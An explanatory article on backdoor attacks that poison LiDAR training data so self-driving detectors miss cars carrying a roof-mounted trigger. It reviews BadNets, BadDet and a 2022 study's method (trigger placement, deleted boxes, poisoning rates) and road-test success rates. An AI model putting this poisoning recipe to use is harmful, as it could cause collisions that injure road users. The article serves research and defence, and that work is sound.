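# LiDAR backdoor attacks that make self-driving perception miss objects

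## What is LiDAR object detection, and what is a backdoor?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Many self-driving cars carry one. A 3D object detector, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples, uses the LiDAR measurements to list the cars, pedestrians and cyclists around the vehicle. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a small part of the training data so that the detector works normally until a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, appears in front of the sensor. In a disappearance attack, the detector then fails to report the object carrying the trigger, even though the laser has measured that object correctly.

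### From laser pulse to bounding box

A LiDAR emits a short pulse of light in a known direction and records the reflection. If the light takes time *t* to go out and come back, the reflecting surface lies at distance

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the return trip. A reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse puts the surface about 30 metres away. Distance and direction together fix a position in space. The strength of the returning light supplies a fourth number, the reflection intensity, which depends among other things on the material of the surface. The sensor repeats the measurement many thousands of times per scan, and the result is a point cloud: a set of points of the form (*x*, *y*, *z*, intensity), with nothing to indicate which of them belong to the same object.

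Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, count LiDAR's ability to work day and night among its main advantages for self-driving. But LiDAR records points only on surfaces facing the sensor, and the points thin out with distance, so a car may return hundreds of points when it is close and only a handful when it is far down the road.

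A typical detector, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, processes the point cloud in three stages. It first converts the points into a compact, regular representation. It then computes features, which are numbers that summarise local structure such as edges, heights and point density. Finally, it uses the features to produce bounding boxes, each with a position, size and orientation in space, a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes, then remove duplicates and any box that scores below a threshold. An object can therefore go missing because the detector proposed no box for it or scored its box too low, and in both cases the software that steers the car receives no box for it.

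Detectors differ most in how they represent the points. Projection-based detectors flatten the cloud into a 2D image and run the kind of convolutional network developed for photographs. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small cells of fixed size (voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels) and apply 3D convolutions to the grid. SECOND, a widely used example, saves a lot of computation by working only where there are points. Pillar-based detectors use vertical columns instead of cells. The best known, PointPillars, summarises each column and arranges the summaries as an image seen from above, which a fast 2D network can then process. Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD compute features from the points themselves, without a grid, and hybrids such as PV-RCNN combine points with voxels. These differences are an obstacle for an attacker. In *MIRAGE*, a preprint on LiDAR backdoors,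 Parsons and Li (2026) point out that a trigger developed on one kind of detector has to work on another that divides space quite differently.

All of these detectors need training data, which consists of scans in which someone has marked the correct boxes. Recording and labelling these scans takes expensive sensors and a lot of time, so many developers use public data sets. Backdoor papers often use KITTI, recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. Both supply LiDAR scans with labelled 3D boxes. KITTI is older and smaller, and researchers mostly use its labels for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers also use these sets in place of data they don't have. For example, Parsons and Li had not yet recorded their own scans, so they used part of KITTI to represent what a data-collecting vehicle would encounter. Companies can also get scans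 from users of self-driving cars, who usually label their own scans, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave a definition for image classifiers that carries over well to detectors. Let *F*\* be an honestly trained model and *F*′ the backdoored one. Let *P*(*x*) equal 1 if the input *x* carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants two things:

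- On the user's own validation data, *F*′ reaches at least the accuracy *a*\* that the user demands.
- For every input with *P*(*x*) = 1, *F*′ gives an output of the attacker's choosing, which differs from the output of *F*\*.

A buyer who tests a backdoored model on ordinary data will find nothing wrong with it, because ordinary data do not contain the trigger. In a disappearance attack on a LiDAR detector, the trigger makes the model output no box for an object that is there.

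Attackers usually meet both conditions by poisoning the training data. The poisoning rate is the number of altered samples divided by the total number of training samples, so 50 altered scans in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.5%. When comparing studies, it matters what each one counts as a sample. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a study of camera-based detectors, counts each image as one sample, and one poisoned image can contain several objects with triggers.

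A dirty-label attack alters the labels along with the sensor data. In a dirty-label disappearance attack, the training set contains a scan of a car with no box around it. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct and changes only the sensor data, or the scene before the sensor records it. Parsons and Li consider the dirty-label assumption implausible because crowd-sourced labels are reviewed and companies that label their own data control the process tightly. But if users annotate what they upload, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the attacker can also be the annotator, and stopping the attack then depends on how well the company checks what it receives.

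Two scores appear in almost every experiment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test objects carrying the trigger on which the attack succeeds. If 100 cars carry the trigger and the detector reports no box for 90 of them, the ASR is 90%. Studies differ on details such as how closely a box must fit a car for the car to count as found. The ASR also needs a baseline, because a benign detector (one trained only on unaltered data) misses some cars too, and may miss more when an object covers part of a car. Gu and colleagues ran this kind of control with a sticker-sized yellow square on images of traffic signs. The square lowered a benign network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and a backdoored network's to 1.3%. The square reduced accuracy somewhat by itself, but the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the backdoored network's drop.

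The other score, mean average precision (mAP), measures a detector's overall accuracy. It relies on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between a predicted box and the true one divided by the total space they cover. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a set threshold, which is 0.5 in the work of Chan and colleagues. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold varies, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

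A successful backdoor leaves mAP on unaltered test data close to that of a benign detector. Even on data full of triggers, mAP can be a poor indicator of the attack because, as Chan and colleagues note, the average over many classes hardly changes when only one class vanishes. In COCO, a camera data set with 80 classes, losing one class completely lowers mAP by at most 1.25 percentage points. The same loss would be hard to overlook on a benchmark with three classes, but only if the test data contained the trigger, and testers have no reason to include it.

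### Evasion attacks and LiDAR spoofing

Two other kinds of attack can also make a self-driving car miss an object, and they call for different defences.

In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't tamper with training but searches for an input that the model already gets wrong, such as a sticker with a specially computed pattern. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker creates the fault deliberately, and so has more freedom to choose a trigger that attracts less notice. In principle, it is easy to distinguish the two attacks by testing the object on a second detector of the same design, trained on data known to be sound. A backdoor becomes a serious possibility if only the suspect detector misses the object, whereas if both miss it, the cause is a weakness of the design or of ordinary training. In practice, few people have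 such a second detector or know which object to test.

LiDAR spoofing attacks the sensor by sending it false laser signals. In research for the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium, a team led from the University of Florida used a laser to imitate LiDAR reflections, and the sensor discarded the genuine reflections from a real obstacle. A later demonstration by researchers in California and Japan, described in UCI News' *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024), made nonexistent objects appear and real objects disappear. In these cases the point cloud itself is wrong, and even a perfect detector would have trouble with it. With a backdoor, the point cloud is correct and includes all the points from the missed car, so a person who plotted them could find the car. Better sensors therefore don't fix a backdoor, and spoofing can't be prevented by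 cleaning the training data.

In the American debate over Chinese-made LiDAR, "back door" also means hidden access to a device through which data could leave it. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) reports a claim by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, that such back doors had been found in robots. It also includes a LiDAR maker's reply that its sensors cannot store data and so could not send any to China.

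### From image classifiers to LiDAR detectors

In *BadNets*, the attacker is an outside service that trains a network from a user's design and data, then returns it to the user. Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of the digits with the trigger, while its average error on ordinary digits was about half a percent, the same as that of a network without a backdoor. They then tested three sticker-like triggers on photographs of American traffic signs. With each trigger, the backdoored network labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network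 labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a picture of a single sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The same researchers found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons survived when the researchers retrained part of the network on Swedish signs, although the backdoor became much weaker. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% of signs with the trigger for a network that had never contained a backdoor.

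In the spring of 2021, two groups applied backdoor attacks to point clouds. In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and Zhao (2021) reported success rates above 95% when they altered labels and around 50% when they left them correct, an early measure of how much the clean-label restriction can reduce an attack's success rate. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) used as the trigger a small cluster of extra points that a real object in the scene could produce. Their success rate was at least 87%, without any knowledge of the victim's classifier.

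Both groups attacked classifiers, which receive the points of one object and only have to label it. Finding the object in a crowded street is a separate problem. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* that routine processing, such as deleting stray points or rotating the training samples, can stop the early triggers from working, and that people who inspect the data can spot them. Their own trigger changes the intensity values but not the object's shape.

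*BadDet*, which dealt with camera images, is the founding work on backdoors in detectors. Chan and colleagues assumed a less powerful attacker than the one in *BadNets*: this attacker can publish a poisoned data set but has no access to the training. Because a detector gives many answers for every image, a backdoor can change its output in several ways, and they defined four attacks. In object generation, the trigger makes the detector report an object that does not exist. Regional misclassification changes the class of the object next to the trigger, and global misclassification changes the class of every object in the image. In object disappearance, the detector fails to report the object next to the trigger. They tested the attacks on two common detectors, Faster-RCNN and YOLOv3, and proposed a defence called Detector Cleanse.

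*ODPure* (2026) still uses this scheme, but merges the two misclassification attacks into one. It defines disappearance as the failure to output either the box or the label of the targeted object. Other researchers have combined the effects in an attack named Detector Collapse, cited in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), in which one backdoor can cause misclassification, disappearance and false objects across a whole scene. Chan and colleagues wrote in *BadDet* that their attacks could extend to the physical world, but *BadDet+* (2026) points to work from 2024 in which synthetic triggers of this kind carried over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs.

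A trigger for a camera detector can be a patch of overwritten pixels. Point clouds are harder to alter this way because each point comes from a physical surface, so moving a car's points would mean reshaping the car. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published the first study of backdoors in LiDAR object detection. They avoided this problem by keeping the existing points and adding those of an ordinary object placed in the scene. They also altered the bounding boxes, and nearly all the LiDAR studies that Parsons and Li list likewise rely on altered, or "dirty", labels.

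## How can training data teach a detector to miss an object?

During training, a detector treats everything outside a labelled box as background. An attacker can exploit this without changing the training program by deleting the boxes around cars that carry a trigger. Training then lowers the detector's scores for those cars and leaves its scores for other cars almost unchanged.

### Objects, background and missing boxes

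A detector scores many candidate locations, and a high score means that an object is probably there. PIXOR, the detector that Zhang and colleagues attacked in most of their 2022 experiments, works on a map of the scene seen from above. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle*, a 2022 thesis, describes part of PIXOR's task as deciding whether each pixel of this map is an object. A map of 70 by 80 metres, divided into cells 40 centimetres square, has 35,000 candidate locations, and a car 4 metres long and 1.6 metres wide covers about 40 of them.

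Training requires a label for every candidate region, but annotators only draw boxes around objects. A matching rule uses those boxes to label the regions. In the common version, described in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), a region is a positive example ("object") if its overlap with a labelled box exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and a negative example ("background") otherwise. Background is therefore inferred from the absence of a box.

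This works as long as every object has a box. If a car's box is missing, the candidates on top of the car become examples of background, even though the car's points are still in the scan. In the map above, deleting one car's box changes about 40 of the 35,000 answers, or roughly 0.1%. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied data sets in which most objects have no box.

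Training adjusts the detector's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. For PIXOR, *Enabling 3D Object Detection with a Low-Resolution LiDAR* (2021) gives the loss as

*L* = λ₁ · *L*(classification) + λ₂ · *L*(regression),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The classification part measures whether the detector correctly separates objects from background, and the regression part measures errors in the size, centre and orientation of the boxes. Regression needs a true box for comparison. For a car without a box, only the classification part has any effect, and it pushes the car's score towards zero. The attacker therefore doesn't need to invent a false position or size.

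Annotators also leave out boxes by accident, and researchers noticed the effect long before anyone tried it as an attack on LiDAR. According to *Scalable, High-Quality Object Detection* (2014), a detector incurs a large loss when it gives a real but unlabelled object a confident score, which may make it too cautious and cause it to find fewer objects. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) tracked detections during training by removing 10% of the labels at random and comparing detection rates before and after the model trained on the affected images. The model had learned from other, labelled examples to detect the objects whose labels were missing, but training on the images without those labels suppressed the detections.

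If boxes are omitted at random, nothing in the scene distinguishes the cars that lack them from other cars, so a detector can reduce its loss only by lowering its scores for cars in general. In a backdoor attack, every car without a box carries the trigger, so the detector can lower its scores for those cars alone.

### The training objective

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, a study of LiDAR backdoors that depend on reflective materials, write the objective as a sum of two averages:

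minimise, over the weights of *f*: mean of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean samples + mean of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*\*) over poisoned samples.

Here *f* is the detector, *x* is an unaltered scan and *y* is its correct label. The scan *x*′ contains the trigger, and *y*\* is the label the attacker chose for it. In a disappearance attack, *y*\* has no box for the target because the attacker has removed it. Other cars in the same scan can keep their boxes.

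The developer doesn't know that the training loss has a clean part and a poisoned part. Training draws scans from one mixed collection and reduces the average loss over all of them. If the poisoning rate is *r*, the clean part has a weight of 1 − *r* and the poisoned part a weight of *r*. At the 15% rate that Chaturvedi and colleagues used, these weights are 0.85 and 0.15. To fit the whole collection well, a detector has to find the labelled cars and miss the cars with the trigger. Developers normally take a low training loss as a good sign, but a backdoored detector can also have a low loss, and may even need the backdoor to reach it.

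Most detectors treat background either as its own class or as the result when every class scores low, so *BadDet+* describes disappearance as a special case of misclassification, with "background" as the attacker's target class. Making a pedestrian disappear is simpler than turning one into a car because the detector doesn't have to produce a convincing new box, and its training data already contains far more examples of background than of anything else.

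### A worked example

In this simplified example with invented numbers, each car has a single candidate location. Of the 1,100 cars in the training set, 1,000 are plain cars with correct boxes, and 100 carry the trigger and have no box.

The detector gives each car a score *p* between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, is −ln *p* for a car labeled with a box and −ln(1 − *p*) for a car without one. For a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the car has a box and 2.30 nats if it doesn't, so it is about twenty times as large when this confident score contradicts the label.

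A model that ignores the trigger has to give all 1,100 cars the same score. Its total loss is

−1,000 · ln *p* − 100 · ln(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest at *p* = 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, where it is about 335 nats. The 100 cars without boxes account for about 240 of those nats, although they are only 9% of the cars.

Suppose the model can now use the trigger. It computes a raw score *s* = *b* + *w* · *t*, where *t* is 1 if the car carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and converts this to a score *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The weight *b* applies to all cars and *w* only to those with the trigger. Suppose also that training starts with *w* at zero and every score at 0.91. Each labelled car pushes *b* up with a strength of 0.09, and each unlabelled car pushes it down with a strength of 0.91. There are ten times as many labelled cars, so these pushes cancel out. But only the unlabelled cars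 carry the trigger, so only they affect *w*, and all 100 push it down. As *w* becomes negative, the scores of the cars with the trigger fall. Those cars then push *b* down less strongly, so *b* rises. With scores of 0.99 for plain cars and 0.01 for cars with the trigger, the total loss is about 11 nats. With 0.999 and 0.001 it is about 1.1, and it can approach zero.

The best score for these cars rises if the developer adds correctly labelled cars carrying the same object. With 100 added, the model trains on 200 cars that look alike, half of them with boxes, so the best score is 100/200 = 0.5. With 300 added, the best score is 300/400 = 0.75.

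| Training set | Best loss if the model ignores the trigger | Best loss if the model uses it | Best score for cars with the trigger, if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plain cars with boxes, 100 trigger cars without | 335 nats | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| The same, plus 100 trigger cars with boxes | 344 nats | 139 nats | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 300 trigger cars with boxes | 360 nats | 225 nats | 0.75 |

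The model can still reduce its loss by using the trigger, but the reduction falls from 335 nats in the first row to 206 in the second and 135 in the third. A car with the trigger never quite scores as high as a plain car because the 100 contradictory examples remain in the training set, but the detector still reports it if its score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would report the car in both the second and third rows. One proposed defence therefore adds correctly labelled cars with objects on them to the training set, although a defender seldom knows which object to add.

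The example also shows why accuracy on clean data barely changes. A plain car has *t* = 0, so *w* · *t* is zero however negative *w* has become, and the score depends on *b* alone. Training on only the 1,000 plain cars would also raise *b* until their scores approached 1, so a test on scans without the trigger can't distinguish the resulting model from the backdoored one. A model that ignores the trigger gives plain cars a lower score, 0.91, because it has to fit the contradictory labels with the same score for every car.

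Real networks recognise a trigger through features that also respond to other things, such as roof racks or tall vehicles, rather than through a switch like *t*, so the backdoor can also affect cars without the trigger. In the 2022 LiDAR study, Zhang and colleagues found that recall on clean data fell by less than 10 percentage points.

Some detectors use focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already scores correctly. It was adapted to 3D detection because background candidates greatly outnumber objects. *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018) reports that networks trained with it give lower scores to the objects they detect. With the usual exponent of 2 and no other weighting, the best single score in the example would fall from 0.91 to about 0.70. A model that uses the trigger could still bring its loss close to zero, so focal loss doesn't remove the advantage of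 learning the backdoor.

### What the gradient maps show

In the example, a negative *w* means the trigger counts against detection. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real detector, a PIXOR model trained on data in which 14% of the scans were poisoned. The trigger was a ball-shaped object on the roof.

The researchers describe PIXOR as dividing the space around the car into a grid and giving each cell the value 1 if it contains points and 0 if it doesn't. For each cell, they calculated the gradient of the detection confidence, the rate at which confidence changes with the cell's value. Points in a cell help the model detect the car if the gradient is positive and hinder it if the gradient is negative. They then drew the gradients as a coloured overhead map for one vehicle from KITTI, with and without the trigger. The gradients at the trigger's location were large and negative.

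This result is expected from the training objective. The detector has learned to treat points at that place on a car as evidence of background, and this evidence can outweigh the points from the rest of the car.

But the maps cover only one vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues didn't publish the same map for a benign detector. A bulky object on the roof might also make that detector somewhat less likely to detect a car, because few cars in the training data carry one. Gradient size is hard to interpret as well. In the worked example, the gradient of *p* with respect to *t* is *p*(1 − *p*) · *w*, which is close to zero whenever the score is close to 0 or 1, even if *w* is strongly negative. The maps support the proposed mechanism, but the success rates are a better measure of the backdoor's strength.

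### Why detection is harder to backdoor than classification

Unlike a classifier that gives one answer per input, a detector can give several, so a backdoor has to change some of them and leave the rest alone. Chan and colleagues note that a camera detector has to learn how the trigger relates to several objects in one image. On a busy street, a trigger on one car's roof should remove that car's bounding box without affecting the box for the car in the next lane.

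A single car also has many overlapping candidates, and the detector still reports the car if any one of them keeps a high score, so the trigger has to suppress them all. Suppose a car has 20 candidates and the trigger suppresses each one 99% of the time. If these outcomes were independent, the trigger would suppress all 20 only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The real figure should be higher, because neighbouring candidates cover nearly the same points and their scores usually fall together.

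Chan and colleagues say the structure of detectors is a second difficulty. Some detectors have several sub-modules, and a missing box doesn't affect them all equally. In Faster-RCNN, one network discards most of the background and another classifies the remaining regions. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* explains that a missing box has little effect on the first network, because the negative regions used to train it are less likely to contain a well-centred object. The missing box considerably affects the second network, which receives most of the objects.

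With LiDAR, the detector also has to learn to recognise the same trigger at different distances, even though the number of points it returns falls roughly with the square of the distance. A trigger that returns 160 points at 10 metres returns about 10 at 40 metres. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the effect of this with triggers on a real vehicle. At medium range, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases when the simulated triggers in the training data became sparser with distance, as real ones do, and in 30% when they didn't. At far range the figures were 100% and 69%, so success didn't simply fall as the points thinned out.

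The part of the trigger that a car records also depends on whether the car approaches from behind or from the left, so Zhang and colleagues varied the angle between sensor and trigger in their simulated data. Attacks that overwrite a patch of pixels don't need this step, because the patch looks the same wherever the attacker puts it.

After the sensor has recorded the trigger, the detector's processing can remove some of its detail. *PIXOR* (2019) acknowledges that projecting points onto a 2D map and dividing them into cells loses information. In the grid that Zhang and colleagues describe, a cell with one trigger point has the same value as a cell with thirty. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) grouped points into vertical columns in *PointPillars*, which helped their detector process 62 scans per second. However, an object on a roof shares its columns with the roof underneath. The model computes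 a set of features from the points in each column and keeps only the highest value of each feature, as *AFDet* (2020) explains, so a trigger point affects the result only if it produces one of those values. Parsons and Li add that voxel and pillar detectors keep a limited number of points per cell, so part of a trigger may be lost before the network processes the scan.

A backdoor can still work when processing blurs the trigger, because the same processing takes place during training and the detector can learn the blurred version. But the trigger must remain recognisable at different distances and angles, and to a detector the attacker may not have been able to examine.

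Experiments on camera detectors show that the result can depend heavily on the model. *BadDet+* stamped a small coloured square on objects in COCO images and deleted those objects' boxes, the same mechanism as in the worked example. The attack hid 35% of the objects with the trigger from FCOS, 40% from Faster-RCNN and 97% from DINO. On a set of traffic signs, with the trigger in fixed positions, it hid 59%, 4% and 94% respectively. Faster-RCNN's two stages may explain part of its resistance, but FCOS has only one stage and resisted the attack about as well on COCO, so there must be other causes.

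The DINO model that reached 97% on COCO had a clean mAP of 38.0, compared with 50.4 without a backdoor. Some of this loss may have come from the retraining itself, because every attack that the researchers tried on DINO with COCO lowered its mAP by at least four points. Raising the poisoning rate helped the attack only modestly and severely reduced clean accuracy. These detectors behaved partly like the model in the worked example that ignores the trigger and lowers its scores for everything.

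Success rose to between 97% and 98% on all three COCO detectors when the attacker could also change the loss to penalize the model for confidently detecting an object with the trigger. An attacker who only supplies data can't do this. The researchers conclude that altered data alone is an unreliable way to make objects disappear.

That conclusion may underestimate attacks on LiDAR. The squares were at most 24 pixels wide, whereas a bulky object on a roof changes the car's shape in the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger triggers work better because they produce more points for the model to learn from.

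## What did the first LiDAR study, in 2022, find?

Zhang and colleagues presented their study at SenSys, a conference on networked sensors, in November 2022. In their main road tests, the backdoored detector missed a car with an ordinary object on its roof in 96% or 97% of scans. All the road tests used the same target car, LiDAR and detector, and the attacker knew how that detector was built.

### What the attacker can and can't do

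In the study's scenario, a company trains its own detector partly on scans from outside contributors, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker wants a self-driving car to fail to detect the car in front of it, which could cause a rear-end collision. Zhang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud and unfair competition between self-driving companies as motives.

The attacker can record or simulate scans, change the boxes in them and submit them. They can also put an object on a car and park the car on the road. They have no access to the training process or to the scans that honest contributors supply. They know the architecture of the victim's detector, which is the design of the network, but not the weights it learns in training. The researchers consider this realistic because some companies publish their driving software and an employee could leak the design. The attacker can then train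 a surrogate model of the same design.

The basic attack uses the surrogate only to choose where on the roof the trigger goes. The other steps, adding the object's points to a scan and deleting the car's box, don't depend on the detector's design. A second version, which puts the trigger on artificial clusters of points instead of real cars, needs the surrogate for more than placement and did somewhat worse in most tests.

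Evasion attacks had already hidden cars from LiDAR detectors, but they used less convenient objects than the backdoor, which needs only one common object. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues computed a shape to put on a car's roof, but Zhang and colleagues note that such a shape is hard to make precisely. Another attack needed several objects, in positions that suited only one scene.

### Why the researchers searched for a position

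A real detector has to separate cars with the trigger from plain cars by their features, without a switch like *t* in the worked example. An object may change a car's features a lot in one position and very little in another. The larger the change, the easier it is for training to lower the scores of cars with the trigger without also lowering those of plain cars, so the detector learns the backdoor more readily.

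Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the position where the object most changes the surrogate's features for a car. They compared these features with and without the object across varied scans, so that the position would work in different surroundings. They considered only positions on the roof, because an object there is close to the car and seldom hidden from the sensor.

This method assumes that the victim's detector computes features similar to the surrogate's, although the two learn from different scans. An object that greatly changes a car's features might also make a benign detector miss the car, so the backdoor may not explain every miss. The study doesn't report how often benign detectors missed cars for this reason.

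### Results in simulation

The victim's detector was PIXOR, and the clean part of its training set was 3,187 KITTI scans. The surrogate was trained on other KITTI scans. This helped the attacker because both models used data from the same recording project, whereas a real attacker's data might come from a different sensor and different streets.

The researchers used a simulated ball as the trigger. In each poisoned scan, they placed it on a random two-thirds of the cars and deleted those cars' bounding boxes. The other cars kept theirs, so a single scan could contain both labelled cars without the ball and unlabelled cars with it. A poisoning rate of 14% means about 519 poisoned scans alongside the 3,187 clean ones.

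The researchers tested the detector by putting the ball on cars in 100 other KITTI scans and counting how many of those cars it missed. They also compared its recall on unaltered scans with that of a benign detector.

| | Small ball | Medium ball | Large ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, position found by search | 71% | 85% | 92% |
| ASR, random position on the roof | 53% | 60% | 74% |
| Loss of recall on clean data, position found by search | 2 points | 1 point | 7 points |
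| Loss of recall on clean data, random position | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |

The search raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, but with the large ball, the attack succeeded on about three-quarters of the cars even without the search. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can still pick a position at random, so the second row roughly shows how well the attack works on PIXOR without that knowledge.

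The figures for random positions are averages over several runs. Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeating runs for the position found by search, so differences of a point or two in clean recall probably mean little.

They describe the backdoored detector's performance on clean data as similar to a benign detector's because recall always fell by less than 10 points. That standard is generous, since a loss of 7 points means that the detector misses 7 more cars in every 100. Such a loss would worry a developer who had a benign detector for comparison, but the victim in this scenario doesn't have one. False boxes also don't affect recall, and the study doesn't report precision or mAP. Parsons and Li write that the attack preserved a high mAP on clean scenes, but the 2022 paper contains no such result.

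Lower poisoning rates weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With the large ball, the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time when 2% of the training scans (about 65) were poisoned, and more than 70% of the time at 6% (about 203). These counts are small partly because the training set is small. If the share of poisoned scans matters more, an attacker would need to poison 20,000 scans to reach 2% of a company's million. If the absolute number matters more, far fewer might be enough. The researchers never varied the amount of clean data, so the study can't show which matters more.

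They also tried the basic attack on two other detectors at the 14% rate. It succeeded on 83% of cars with PointPillars and 63% with VoxelNet, while clean recall fell by 7 and 6 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack worked less often on VoxelNet because its training includes altered copies of the scans, which may help it learn more robust features of vehicles, but they didn't test this. They also don't say whether they repeated the position search for each detector, so the results show that the attack can work on other designs, but not how well it works when the attacker has prepared it for a different detector.

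### When the trigger differs from the one in training

An attacker who puts a physical object on a car won't reproduce the training conditions exactly, so the researchers changed one condition at a time. Small shifts in the ball's position lowered the success rate only slightly. This is compatible with the weaker results for random positions, because positions on a roof can differ by much more than the shifts they tried.

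The object's size mattered more. A detector trained with the large ball missed 92% of cars with the large ball and 69% with the medium one. A detector trained with the medium ball missed 85% with the medium ball and 94% with the large one. The attack therefore weakened when the object was smaller than in training, but not when it was larger.

The tests with different shapes gave a less obvious result:

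| Object on the roof in the test | Detector trained with a ball | Detector trained with a cylinder | Detector trained with a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 92% | 80% | 91% |
| Cylinder | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Cube | 52% | 39% | 68% |

The cube was the least effective object in every column, including the one for the detector trained with cubes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shape, but the cube's side was only half the ball's diameter, so size may explain much of the difference.

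The detector trained with cubes missed 91% of cars with a ball on the roof, even though its poisoned scans contained no balls. It had apparently learned to ignore cars with any bulky object on the roof. The researchers count this as robustness, since the attacker doesn't have to match the original object. But luggage on a car's roof could also trigger the backdoor. Such accidental activations would endanger people the attacker never meant to target, and might lead someone to discover the backdoor. The study didn't test for them in ordinary traffic.

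Finally, the researchers tested the detector on 50 scans in which several cars carried the ball, and it missed 96% of those cars. They say the earlier tests mainly involved scans with one target car, but they also describe the set-up as having a trigger on every car in the scan, so it is unclear how different the conditions were.

### The road tests

For the road tests, Zhang and colleagues mounted a 64-beam LiDAR on the roof of one car and used a black Honda sedan as the target. They trained PIXOR much as before, at a poisoning rate of 14%, with simulated triggers in the poisoned scans. Real trigger objects appeared only in the test. The road tests are the most informative part of the study because they show whether a backdoor trained on simulated triggers also responds to real objects, as an attacker would need it to.

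The first object was a luggage bag. The car with the LiDAR approached the Honda from the left, the right and behind, starting 30 metres away and stopping at 5. The researchers recorded 187 frames (single scans) with the bag and 187 without it. With the bag in place, the detector missed the Honda in 96% of frames. Without the bag, its recall was 6 percentage points lower than that of a detector without the backdoor. The second object was a large ball, and the attack succeeded in 97% of 130 frames.

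They then repeated the variations from the simulation and added traffic:

| Road test | Frames with the object | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Luggage bag | 187 | 96% |
| Large ball | 130 | 97% |
| Bag, slightly out of position | 427 | 92% |
| Ball, moved to other places on the roof | 152 | 90% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% |
| Bag, target car moving | 256 | 95% |
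| Ball, another car driving past | 177 | 92% |

Whether the target car was moving or parked made almost no difference. This is plausible because a moving car fills much the same cells of PIXOR's grid as a parked one. In the last test, the detector still reported the passing car, so the backdoor affected only the car with the ball. The detector had learned this from poisoned scans that contained both labelled and unlabelled cars.

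The largest drop, from 96% to 76%, came when the researchers replaced the bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase but kept the detector trained with the bag. Both were smaller than the bag, so the drop agrees with the simulation results on size. The detector still missed the car in about three out of four frames, although it had not trained with either object.

The large ball did slightly better on the road (97%) than in simulation (92%), but this doesn't mean that real conditions favour the attack, because the two tests differed. The road tests used a single car at close range, where both the car and the object return many points, whereas the KITTI scans contain many different cars in everyday traffic. The road tests also covered only the nearest quarter of the LiDAR's 120-metre range. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 25-metre approach in 1.8 seconds. A self-driving car should detect a stationary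 vehicle well before it gets that close, and the study doesn't show whether the backdoor would hide the Honda at 60 or 80 metres.

### How far the results extend

The road tests contain 1,714 frames with an object on the roof, all of the same Honda. We can't tell from them how the attack would work on a van, a lorry or a low sports car, whose roofs are at different heights. The researchers suggest that the method could also hide bicycles and pedestrians, but they tested neither. They tested only LiDAR and acknowledge that a car with cameras might still detect the target.

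Such narrow testing is common in this field. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps. By that standard, a study with eight road tests did more than many others, though eight tests are still a small basis for claims about traffic in general.

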